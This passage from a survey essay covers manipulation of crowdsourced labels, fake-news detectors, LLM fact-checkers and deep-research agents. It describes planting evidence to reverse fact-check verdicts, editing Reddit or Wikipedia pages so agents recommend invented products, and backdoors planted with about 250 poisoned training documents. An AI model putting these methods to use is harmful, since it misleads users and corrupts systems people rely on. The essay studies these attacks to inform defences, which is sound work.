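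One lie in 1,000 answers lowers a worker's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, too little to detect from the worker's record. Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, observe that a group with a single target benefits from rating everything else accurately, since this gains the system's trust. On a paid platform, the group would also earn wages for those accurate ratings. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) treats the attack as an optimisation problem, choosing answers that increase errors on the targeted items while making the malicious workers look like normal ones.

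### Questions with known answers

Many operators mix in questions whose answers they already know and drop workers who get too many wrong. With ten such questions and a pass mark of eight, about 95% of guessers fail, but so do 32% of honest workers who are right 80% of the time. To drop fewer honest workers, the operator has to use more questions or accept more guessers.

The test works against guessers even when they are in the majority, because it doesn't compare workers with one another. It assumes workers can't recognise the test questions and that they answer the other questions the same way. A colluder who lies about one item passes easily, because the operator doesn't know that item's answer and so can't use it as a test.

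Colluders can also identify test questions by comparing the items they receive. If each worker receives 90 ordinary items out of 100,000 and 10 test questions from a pool of 50, two workers will share on average two test questions but only 0.08 ordinary items, so almost any question they share is a test. A larger pool would fix this, but checked answers are expensive. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) adds that known answers make little sense for open-ended tasks such as translating a paragraph, where several answers may be equally good.

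### Looking for colluders in the answers

Other methods look for dishonest workers without checking any answers, or with little outside information. Ghosh and colleagues studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on user comments. Their algorithm compares how the same people rated different comments. Accurate raters tend to give two good comments the same rating, and to rate a good comment and an abusive one differently. People who always vote the wrong way do the same. The comparison can therefore divide the comments into two groups, but it can't show which group is abusive, because the pattern would be the same if every vote were reversed.

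To decide, the operator needs to know one person who is right more than half of the time. If that person is right 60% of the time, the proof requires ratings of about 880 items, and enough other raters, for 95% confidence. Ghosh and colleagues call a rater's value to the algorithm competence and define it as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the rater is right. Competence is 0.36 for someone who is right 80% of the time, 0 for someone who guesses, and 1 for someone who is always wrong, because the algorithm can reverse that person's votes.

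Colluders who coordinate all their votes add an error proportional to their number divided by the honest raters' total competence. Ghosh and colleagues also analyse a group that builds up trust and then lies about one item. Suppose there are 100 honest raters who are right 80% of the time, and a long enough history to know everyone's accuracy almost exactly. The probability that five colluders who have been right 95% of the time change the result is then below 1 in 40,000. This bound stops being useful at about 12 colluders, and if only three honest people have rated the item, it gives no guarantee against even one colluder.

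Kleindessner and Awasthi instead measure how often each pair of workers agrees. If workers $j$ and $k$ have average error rates $\varepsilon_j$ and $\varepsilon_k$, they agree with probability

$$1-\varepsilon_j-\varepsilon_k+2\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k+2c_{jk},$$

where $c_{jk}$ measures how far they tend to be unreliable on the same items. It is zero if either worker is equally reliable on every item. Two honest workers who are right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items, an honest worker and a coin tosser on 50%, and two coin tossers who share a coin on 100%. Dawid and Skene's model leaves out $c_{jk}$, so it has to explain the last figure by accuracy.

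The extra term creates more unknowns than the agreement rates alone can determine. Kleindessner and Awasthi proved that at most one solution exists in which the number of honest workers exceeds half by at least two. An honest worker has a fixed error rate below one half, and the others may collude in any way. With 100 workers, the method tolerates 48 colluders. If exactly half are honest, there can be two solutions, with a different half honest in each. Even when the method succeeds, it finds only each worker's average error rate, so a worker who lies about one item still looks reliable.

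*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) describes a "soft" method that penalizes workers when their answers conflict. For each disputed item, the method divides one penalty point among the workers who gave one answer and another point among those who gave the other, so a worker in a small minority receives a larger share. This usually exposes careless workers, but colluders can exploit it by labelling more items than anyone else.

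For example, 100 honest workers might label 1,000 items, with five of them on each item, while six colluders give the wrong answer on all 1,000. Honest workers make up most of the workforce but are outnumbered six to five on every item. Each honest worker has an average penalty of 1/5 and each colluder 1/6, so an operator who removes the workers with the highest penalties will remove honest ones.

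The "hard" method gives each whole point to a single worker, spreads the points as evenly as possible and adds up each worker's total. The six colluders then share 1,000 points, or about 167 each, while the honest workers average 10 each. The method also heavily penalizes an honest worker who labels many disputed items.

On five real datasets, removing up to ten workers with these methods improved the accuracy of six ways of combining labels by 9.8% on average. Jagabathula and colleagues take this as a sign that the removed workers didn't follow the standard models, but nobody knew whether any of them were attackers. They also prove that if $k$ colluders see the honest answers, they can choose their own answers so that no method that relies on the answers alone can tell them from $k$ of the honest workers. For some items, no such method can then do better than guessing the correct label.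 The number of these items depends on which workers labelled which items.

### A few checked answers in place of an honest majority

An honest majority lets the operator choose between groups of workers who contradict each other. A few answers that the operator has checked can do the same, even if most workers are dishonest.

Steinhardt and colleagues consider a requester who wants to find the best items in a large collection, such as the best 10% of contributions to a dataset. A fraction $\alpha$ of the raters is reliable, and the rest may collude, knowing fully how the reliable ones behave. If $\alpha$ is below one half, a group of colluders can copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly but with the items shuffled, so that they rate item 7 the way the reliable raters rate item 52. The requester then can't tell from the raters' ratings alone which group is reliable, but can find out by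 also rating a few items personally.

The method relies on the reliable raters roughly agreeing about which items are better, so that they form one large group with similar ratings. If they are 20% of all raters, there can be at most five separate groups of that size, and the requester only has to find out which one to trust. If each wrong group's list of labels is wrong on at least 20% of items, checking 20 randomly chosen items without error is enough to expose all four wrong lists with 95% confidence. With 50 lists, 31 checks are enough. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of lists and doesn't depend on how many workers or items there are.

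Finding the groups is harder because two raters who each see a few random items rarely rate the same one. Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm estimates the missing ratings by looking for a complete table in which many rows follow the same few patterns. It also limits how many items each rater can place among the best. Otherwise, a spammer who praised half of all items would have more influence than an honest rater who praised 10%.

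The method assumes that chance decides who rates which item and that reliable raters make independent errors. They may be harsher or more lenient than the requester. If the requester wants the best share $\beta$ of the items, the theorem promises a selection whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible, with 99% probability. Up to constant factors, this takes

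$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\ \text{ratings per worker and}\ \ \frac{\ln(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2}\ \text{by the requester}.$$

For $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=\epsilon=0.1$, these come to 12.5 million and about 6,200. No worker will rate millions of items, so the theorem proves that the approach is possible but doesn't provide a practical method. Steinhardt and colleagues expect that the first number can be lowered and that the second is close to the minimum.

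Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, extended the idea from ratings to a wide class of learning problems. Their algorithm produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which must be accurate, and they then use a trusted set to choose one. About $\log m$ checked examples should be enough to choose among $m$ candidates. The method requires the honest data to follow a reasonably regular pattern, so that dishonest data that look very different form a separate cluster and dishonest data that look similar can shift the answer only slightly. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) tries to make the candidates more accurate, because those from earlier algorithms were rather inaccurate and so was the answer chosen from them.

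Colluders who target a single item can still escape detection. If they agree with the reliable raters on 9,999 items and lie about one, they are practically indistinguishable from those raters, and random checks will almost certainly miss the lie. An operator who knows which items matter most should check those directly.

### Limits on new accounts

A trusted set doesn't stop an attacker from opening new accounts whenever the old ones lose their influence. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, propose limiting the damage each account can do. Their system predicts how much a user will like an item, and each rating from someone else changes the prediction. When the user later rates the item, the system works out whether each change made the prediction better or worse, and adds to or subtracts from that rater's credit. It then limits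 the rater's influence on the next item so that the rater can do no more harm than the credit earned so far plus a small allowance of $c/n$.

As a result, $n$ fake accounts can do at most $c$ of net damage in total, whatever share of the raters they make up. Accounts have to earn influence, as with the trust scores for people who report spam. An account that repeats what others have already said barely changes the prediction and so earns little. But the limit applies to net damage, so an account that has done five units of good can then do five units of harm to a single item. The limit also doesn't cover any indirect effect of a false rating on later predictions.

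Under this protection, the system ignores part of what honest newcomers know until they have built up credit. The information lost from each newcomer is at most proportional to $\log(n/c)$. With $c=1$, protecting against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand doubles this limit. Cambridge researchers found that verifying a fake account on X costs ten cents. At that price, an attacker would spend $100 on a thousand accounts and $100,000 on a million.

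Resnick and Sami also proved that no system with the same guarantee can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. A newcomer with real knowledge is hard to distinguish from a lucky guesser until there are many ratings, so a system that limits the influence of guessers must also limit the newcomer's. If the attacker can open unlimited accounts, a system that limits the total damage has to ignore everything honest raters contribute.

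The person who wants recommendations may have to wait as well. Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, study methods whose predictions are a weighted average of what the honest data and the manipulated data would each predict alone. As a user rates more products, it becomes clearer which data fit that user, and the weight on the other data shrinks. If manipulators supply a share $r$ of the data, the average distortion after $n$ ratings by the user is at most

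$$\frac1n\ln\frac1{1-r}.$$

The formula measures distortion on a logarithmic scale. In Yan and Van Roy's example, a system that is right 80% of the time without manipulation is still right at least 75% of the time when 10% of the data is manipulated, if each new user first rates 21 products. By the same formula, each user would have to rate about 140 products if half of the data were manipulated, and about 920 if 99% were. Yan and Van Roy say that the bound covers average distortion and doesn't protect any individual product.

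*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a system in which users repeatedly decide whether to accept something, such as a film or a merchant's offer, and then report how it turned out. If all the members of a group follow the protocol, they will do nearly as well as if they had known from the start which items were good for the group and had accepted only those. This guarantee holds for every such group at the same time, even if most users are malicious or the groups have incompatible tastes. The system works without information about who belongs to which group.

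In the 2014 version, Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, the algorithm keeps a number for each pair of participants, which is the probability that it will let them interact. All pairs start at 1. After each interaction, the algorithm makes small changes to these probabilities, bringing some pairs closer and separating others. If each user makes $k$ decisions with payoffs between −1 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of users is in the group, its members lose on average at most an amount of the order of

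$$\frac{k^{2/3}}{\alpha}.$$

The loss per decision doesn't depend on the total number of users. Ignoring constant factors, it falls to 0.1 after 8,000 decisions per user if half of the users are honest, and after a million if a tenth are. Honest users bear this loss as bad experiences while the system is learning whom to trust. Christiano also proved that some of it is unavoidable, since every dishonest user can inflict a loss of order $k^{1/2}$ on the honest users before they have enough evidence to identify that user.

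The loss is lower when users can see how every option would have turned out. In *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, also by Christiano (2016), users choose between the same sources of advice and share how well each source did. If a small share $\alpha$ of a large population is honest, the loss per honest user is on the order of $\sqrt{k\ln(1/\alpha)}$. With $k = 1{,}000$ decisions and 10% honest users, this expression is about 48, or 0.05 per decision.

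These guarantees are compatible with Resnick and Sami's impossibility result, because as an attacker adds accounts, $\alpha$ approaches zero and the bound on each honest user's loss grows without limit. Under these guarantees, each group also gets results that suit its own members, but a training set usually needs one label per item. Whoever builds the training set must still decide which group to believe, and can use a few checked answers to decide.

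### Real campaigns and language models

Researchers have mostly studied collusion through proofs and simulations. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023), for instance, added artificial workers to real datasets until they supplied half of all labels. The evidence from real platforms mostly concerns public ratings. Jagabathula and colleagues cite studies that found groups of reviewers jointly targeting products on Amazon, and Resnick and Sami mention a market for votes on the news site Digg. *Man vs. Machine* (2014) examined malicious crowdsourcing sites and how attackers can evade or poison the classifiers meant to detect them. It is somewhat harder to fill paid platforms with fake accounts, because workers need a way to receive money.

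Workers who use the same language model can make the same mistakes without colluding. Suppose three of five workers paste every question into a model that is right 90% of the time, and the other two work on their own and are right 80% of the time. The three always give the same answer, so the majority is wrong whenever the model is, which is 10% of the time. If the three were just as accurate but all five workers made their errors independently, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

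How often crowd workers use language models depends heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran surveys with 250 participants and found signs of language model use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific and more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Asking people not to use AI or disabling copy and paste reduced its use but didn't necessarily improve the data. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven survey studies and found significantly more AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that these submissions are routinely approved.

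An attacker could also have AI agents complete the tasks instead of people. Xu and Malkin found no participants using agents that operate a web browser. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video attention check, against 17% of 240 runs by AI agents. That gap may not last. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) gave nine agents the same survey as 3,242 people on Prolific, who were paid £0.75 each. Anyone who can run an agent through such a survey for less than that makes a profit, so even people who don't want to influence the result have a reason to use one.

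All these studies concern surveys, where written answers and keystrokes can reveal that a worker used a language model. A worker who just clicks "spam" or "fine" leaves far less evidence. An operator can still look for accounts that make the same mistakes unusually often, but according to Kleindessner and Awasthi's result, this is only sure to work if more than half of the workers answer independently.

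## False claims and replies that machines read

Crowd workers know that their answers will become labels. People who post and reply online are mostly talking to each other, but programs that detect fake news, check claims or answer questions also use what they write. An attacker can therefore influence these programs by posting in public.

A false reply can affect a fake news detector in two ways. Developers may use replies to label training stories, in which case a false reply changes what the detector learns about stories in general. The trained detector may also take a story's replies as part of its input, in which case a false reply changes how it classifies that one story. As with false posts, deleting the reply later does not change a detector that has already trained on it.

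### Replies as training labels

*Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* describes a simple rule that labels a story "fake" if its replies mix support and denial, on the grounds that stories with conflicting reactions tend to be fake. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) turned this rule into a calculation in *Leveraging Multi-Source Weak Social Supervision for Early Detection of Fake News*. They scored the sentiment of the people sharing a story and labelled the story "fake" if the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, was above 0.15. Two other rules used the sharers' political bias and credibility. On a balanced set of stories that fact-checkers had already judged, the sentiment rule was right 59% of the time and each of the others 74%.

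Under the sentiment rule, an attacker could discredit a true story much more easily than clear a false one. Suppose 20 people share a true story with neutral comments that all score 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. One enthusiastic comment with a score of 0.8 raises the standard deviation to 0.17, so the story is labeled "fake". Now suppose a false story gets ten comments that score 0.5 and ten that score −0.5. An attacker would have to add 203 neutral comments to get that story labeled "real".

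Shu and colleagues combined these weak labels with a small set of checked labels. A second network weighted each weak label, adjusting the weights to improve the detector's results on stories with checked labels. On stories from the fact-checking site GossipCop, one type of detector reached 73% accuracy with checked labels alone, 65% with weak labels alone and 77% with the weighted combination. However, the network gave sentiment labels, which came from the least accurate rule, an average weight of 0.85, almost the same as the 0.87 for checked labels. Nobody was attacking the labels in these tests, and the checked stories, like Gmail's golden dataset, could fail to reveal an attack on a few stories about one company.

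The finished detector uses only the text of the article, so it can classify a new story before anyone has reacted to it, and replies to the story can't change the result.

### Replies as inputs

Detectors that do use replies as inputs are open to a more direct attack. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) describes a program that writes comments to change a detector's verdict without altering the article. In one example, a detector correctly classified a story from *The Guardian* as real, then switched to "fake" after the program added the comment "he's a conservative from a few months ago".

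Le and colleagues trained Malcom to write comments that look human, fit the headline, and push a detector towards the attacker's chosen verdict. An attacker who can't inspect the real detector can train Malcom against a substitute, because the comments often work on other detectors too.

On average, Malcom got the verdict "real" 94% of the time and "fake" 93.5% of the time. Against detectors that the attacker couldn't inspect, it got "real" about 90% of the time. The attack was weaker than these rates suggest, because the baseline for those detectors was already 50% to 65%. This baseline is apparently the share of stories that got the desired verdict without an attack. Copying a real comment from a similar story with the desired label raised the share to between 64% and 82%. The detectors were also fairly weak, classifying only 61% to 78% of stories correctly before the attack.

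The main tests assumed a newly published story with no comments, so a single false comment was the only one the detector had. In another test, where stories already had up to 20 comments, an attacker who could inspect the detector still succeeded at least 80% of the time by adding four comments for every ten already there.

Malcom's comments are difficult to filter out because real ones are messy. A spelling filter removed about a third of the human comments and a smaller share of Malcom's. People recruited online recognised Malcom's comments 61% of the time, but they gave only 46 answers, too few to rule out guessing. Le and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise Malcom's style, which removed roughly 70% of Malcom's comments and 30% of human ones. If a story had ten of each, three of Malcom's comments and seven human ones would remain, or slightly more than four of Malcom's for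 every ten human ones.

Language models have since made such comments easier to write. In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) used three models to generate comments that distort facts, confuse the argument or appeal to emotions. They measured detectors by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fake stories a detector finds with the share of its flagged stories that are actually fake. The comments lowered the score of a detector named dEFEND from 0.902 to 0.727 on one collection of Chinese posts and from 0.884 to 0.557 on another. Emotional comments harmed Tong and colleagues' own detector more than factual distortions did.

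A developer can train a detector to rely less on malicious comments by adding such comments to training stories and keeping the stories' correct labels. This helped some detectors far more than others. On the first Chinese collection, dEFEND recovered only to 0.745, while the detector GenFEND recovered from 0.578 to 0.867. The new detector, which was trained more on whichever type of comment was causing it the most errors, recovered from 0.792 to 0.945. But the same three language models wrote the training and test comments, and Tong and colleagues did not thoroughly test comments from other models or natural ones from social media. Their results therefore don't establish how well the training would work against an attacker who writes differently.

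### Accounts that share other stories

Some detectors judge a story by who shares it. They represent users and stories as a network and combine information from neighbours, so a story looks more suspicious if its sharers also spread other fake stories. An attacker can exploit this without writing anything or touching the target story.

To simplify, suppose a detector scores each account by the share of its posts that are fake, and each story by the average score of the accounts sharing it. Four accounts have shared one fake story and nothing else, so each account scores 1 and so does the story. If the attacker controls one of these accounts and uses it to share four true stories, the account's score drops to 0.2 and the fake story's score drops to 0.8. If 100 such accounts had shared the fake story, the same tactic would lower its score only to 0.992.

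Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, simulated such a campaign using historical Twitter data. The attacker controlled three groups of accounts: cheap bots that could each add one share, partly automated accounts that could add three, and paid workers with good records who could add five. A learning program chose which stories the accounts shared. The detectors had been trained on clean data, so the extra shares changed only the detectors' inputs.

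The attack's success depended heavily on the detector. After the attack, a type of network called GCN misclassified 92% of the fake stories checked by the site PolitiFact, while two others misclassified 33% and 28%. On GossipCop, the rates ranged from 21% to 64%. These rates include any mistakes the detectors would have made without the attack, and the detectors' normal accuracy was between 80% and 88%. Even randomly chosen shares caused GCN to misclassify 45% of the PolitiFact stories.

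Popular stories were harder to attack, as the simplified example suggests. In attacks using ten paid workers, GCN misclassified 30% of fake PolitiFact stories with fewer than ten shares but 6% of those with at least 100. Wang and colleagues advise platforms to watch accounts with good records as closely as obvious bots. Their good records make these accounts useful to an attacker, as with crowd workers who label honestly until it matters.

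### Planting evidence for a fact-checker

An automated fact-checker searches for evidence about a claim instead of relying on readers' reactions, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. An attacker can hide relevant evidence, for example by getting a page deleted or pushing it down the search results, so that the checker has too little to reach the right verdict. The other basic method is to plant misleading evidence that supports the wrong verdict. Planted evidence can also displace genuine evidence, because the checker reads only a few results per search. If it reads five passages and the attacker's five match the query best, it reads none of the genuine ones.

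Recent fact-checking systems use language model agents that split a claim into smaller questions and search for each separately. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple advertisement. An attacker could plant reports that his friends had confirmed the letter was real. A system that also searches for the story's original publisher can find that it came from Scoopertino, a satirical Apple news website.

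The Fact2Fiction attack targets these smaller questions. It splits the claim much as the checker does and prepares consistent false evidence for the parts. The checker publishes an explanation with its original verdict, and the attack uses it to identify the points that decided the verdict and concentrate on them.

He and colleagues tested two agent-based checkers, DEFAME and InFact, each on about 270 real claims that the checker had judged correctly. Each claim had an average of 823 pieces of evidence, so planting 1% meant adding about eight passages of at most 30 words each. The table gives the share of verdicts that the attacker reversed, from "supported" to "refuted" or the other way round. PoisonedRAG is an earlier attack aimed at the claim as a whole.

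| Planted evidence | DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | InFact, PoisonedRAG | InFact, Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| 8% | 42.4% | 63.6% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

At 1%, Fact2Fiction also caused wrong verdicts such as "not enough evidence" on another 13% of claims for DEFAME and 19% for InFact. A crude attack that planted only the false claim, or a sentence calling a true claim false, reversed 17.8% of DEFAME's verdicts and 14.6% of InFact's. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since the language models' wording was partly random.

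The planted passages could reverse verdicts without outnumbering the genuine ones. At 1%, they made up 65% of what DEFAME retrieved and 25% of what InFact retrieved, yet InFact's verdicts were reversed slightly more often.

Publishing explanations helps readers check a verdict but also helps an attacker. The attack concentrated its passages on the points that mattered in the explanation. When it spread them evenly instead, its success at 1% fell from 42.4% to 34.6% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 33.6% on InFact. At 8%, the difference was only three or four percentage points. Keeping the explanations secret would therefore give little protection against an attacker with many passages, and readers would lose a way to spot a wrong verdict.

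Rewording the claim before checking it lowered the success rate at 1% only to about 39%. Removing groups of unusually similar passages lowered it to about 26%. Looking for unnatural language was unlikely to help because the planted passages read like ordinary ones.

### Pages that anyone can edit

He and colleagues put their passages directly into the collection of evidence. On the open web, an attacker must also get a search to return them. Research agents run many searches before writing a report with citations. An attacker can't predict these searches, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that they often return the same few pages, many of which anyone can edit.

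In the study, Cornell Tech researchers asked three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions about comparing products. An attacker could search for a topic, note which editable pages keep coming up, and add a sentence to one of them.

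Zhang and colleagues simulated this without changing any live site. Their software intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and altered them only if they included the chosen page. It then added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search engine's excerpt of that page, which is normally about 25 words long.

| System | Runs in which the altered page came up | Reports naming the invented item, when the page came up | Reports naming it, all runs |
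|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The 38% to 51% mention rates apply only when the altered page reached the agent, so the overall chance that a user would see the invented item is lower. In one test, Co-STORM answered a question about Mexican food near Austin by recommending Sol Azteca, a restaurant that doesn't exist, and cited the altered Reddit page.

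The added words made up about a third of the altered excerpt, which could have made them unusually prominent, but the attack also worked when the agents received whole Reddit threads. There the false text, about 130 words at the end of threads on up to three pages, made up between 0.5% and 4% of everything retrieved. The invented item appeared in the reports in 30% to 53% of the runs in which an altered page was retrieved.

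Some topics were much harder to attack. Editable pages rarely came up in searches about weight-loss supplements, and STORM never recommended the invented cryptocurrency investment. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the results may not carry over to stronger models. The researchers could not test commercial systems without posting falsehoods on the live web, so they counted citations instead. In Gemini Deep Research's reports, 12.1% of citations led to pages written by users, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research.

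Blocking all such sites stops the attack but also removes useful advice from people with experience. In a test on Co-STORM, blocking reduced the pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2. The average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though Zhang and colleagues caution that the score may not capture what the reports lost. Filters for unnatural text would have removed the wrong pages, because the planted sentences were more fluent than real users' comments. Comparing reports with and without the attack didn't help either, since most of each report stayed the same.

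After an early version of the study became public, moderators of Reddit groups about medical supplements reported posts meant to influence AI systems and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 questions adapted from such groups. In 10% of its reports, Co-STORM recommended a supplement that doesn't exist. Reddit and Wikipedia moderators may remove a false post before a search engine finds it, but they can also miss one for years. On Chinese Wikipedia, one editor wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history, and nobody discovered them for more than a decade.

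### What counts as a majority

One mention of the invented restaurant was enough because no other page contradicted it. When pages conflict, a system has to choose which to follow, and it might count them. Suppose ten pages list a bridge as closed and four list it as open. Counting pages favours "closed". But if one person wrote all ten, and two reporters who independently visited the bridge wrote the other four, counting writers favours "open" by two to one.

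Counting origins is right because reports, like crowd workers' votes, multiply the odds only if they are independent. Let $r$ be how many times likelier a report is to appear if a claim is true than if it is false. If $n$ reports are independent, then

$$\text{odds after the reports}=\text{odds before}\times r^{\,n}.$$

With $r=2$ and even prior odds, three independent reports raise the odds that the claim is true to 8 to 1. If two of them are copies that were bound to appear once the original did, the odds are only 2 to 1. If the source would have published the reports whether or not the claim was true, $r$ is 1, and even a thousand reports leave the odds unchanged.

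Repeating a claim can sway language models too. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables that differed in one detail about an invented person, place or product. When each table had a source, the models generally favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But repeating the claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

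In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested copies specifically. They showed four language models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | The same three, with a note that they share one source |
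|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama and phi4, treated copies much like confirmations. The increase for the Gemini models was not statistically significant, and Flash accepted most claims after a single report. When one outlet published all three copies, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%, so the number of outlet names mattered as well as the number of reports. An attacker can make up outlet names as easily as Sybil accounts.

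Adding more copies did not always increase the effect. With ten copies, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4, though some of phi4's answers exceeded the length limit and counted as rejections. All four models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since the reports were their only source of information.

### A backdoor needs less text than a belief

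False text can also affect a language model during training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

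The attack needed a nearly constant number of documents, even though the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Adding more clean text therefore does little to protect a model against this attack. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. In that case, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest set would have needed about 10,800 for the largest.

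Even if 250 posts can plant a backdoor, they may not be enough to change what a model says about a familiar subject. An attacker can choose a backdoor trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text, so even many clean documents will contain few examples that teach the model a different response to it. By contrast, many documents will contradict a false claim about a familiar subject. If 100,000 documents give the correct year for a famous event, 250 false ones make up only about 0.25% of the total. Metales and colleagues cite an experiment in which models changed their answers much more often as the share of false claims in their training text increased, so the percentage seems to matter for factual claims.

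Obscure subjects lie between these cases. If only 25 honest documents mention a small company, 250 false ones make up 91% of the documents about it. This resembles the attack on a new product with few honest ratings. The backdoor experiments didn't test this, so they don't show how many false documents would change a model's output about an obscure company.

### Tracing claims to their origin

A defender could give more weight to trustworthy sources, but an attacker may be able to exploit their reputation. The models in Schuster and colleagues' study favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers, and an attacker can buy followers. A respected site may also host text that anyone can edit. If several respected newspapers reprint one mistaken news agency story, a system that weighs each newspaper separately will count the mistake at full weight each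 time.

Such reprinting is common. Metales and colleagues compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of them. In a sample of 150 matching pairs, 52 came from news agencies, 40 from newspapers with the same owner and 22 from other syndicated material. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages. The true rate of copying is probably higher, because the comparison left out most of the collection and so missed many copies.

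Telling a model where reports came from does not always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected or declined to judge every false claim when a note identified the reports as copies, but the note made no significant difference to Llama or phi4. Even Pro accepted 36% of the false claims when the three reports were worded differently and the note identified them as rewrites of one story. The experimenters supplied the correct origin in these tests, but a real system would have to find it.

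*Beyond Training* (2026) examined retrieval services from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that none provides cryptographic proof of where the retrieved documents came from. The citations are the model's own attributions. A digital signature could prove that a newspaper published an article and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the article is true. The newspaper might have copied the story from an unreliable source, and a signature on a false Reddit comment would confirm only that it came from Reddit.

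The alternative is to look for copies in the text and show the model only one report from each group. This works well for exact and lightly edited copies. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and tested the method with two models. Without it, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims, and with it only 9% of those spread by copying. For Llama, the share fell from between 56% and 62% to 7%. The share of true claims that the two models accepted also fell, by 2.4 and 10 percentage points.

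The detector, which compares wording, found 92% of reprints that had lost their first line and last third, but none of the 600 versions rewritten by three language models. Metales and colleagues therefore also compared the names in each report, because journalists who investigate an event separately tend to mention different people and places, while a rewrite mostly repeats the original names. With this test, phi4 accepted 14% of the false claims the attacker spread through rewrites, but 34% if the rewrites also contained invented details. The test recognised only 17% of the articles that real journalists had derived from a shared source.

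A system that removes copies can still show one report from each side, and it can record the number of copies as a sign of a possible campaign. Cancelling a report against a denial would instead hide that anybody disputes the claim, as discarding contradictory examples does.

If several outlets agree on a false story and each writes its own version with different names and details, comparing the texts cannot expose them. Metales and colleagues leave this problem unsolved. It also affects human ratings of fact-checking notes, where accounts can coordinate without copying each other. A system that requires three independent reports before accepting a claim would accept the colluders' story and reject a true story that only one journalist had investigated.

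## Ratings of fact-checking notes on X

One person with enough accounts can win any vote decided only by the number of votes. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, therefore shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Identical fake accounts can't meet that condition, but an attacker can prepare accounts that seem to hold different views and then have them all support the same note.

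### From a post to a public note

Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Volunteer contributors write short notes under posts they consider misleading, usually with links to sources. Other contributors choose which notes to rate and mark each one "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

Joining Community Notes requires an account active for at least six months, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules, according to Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*. New contributors can only rate notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), they can write notes once their rating score reaches 5, and this score rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't.

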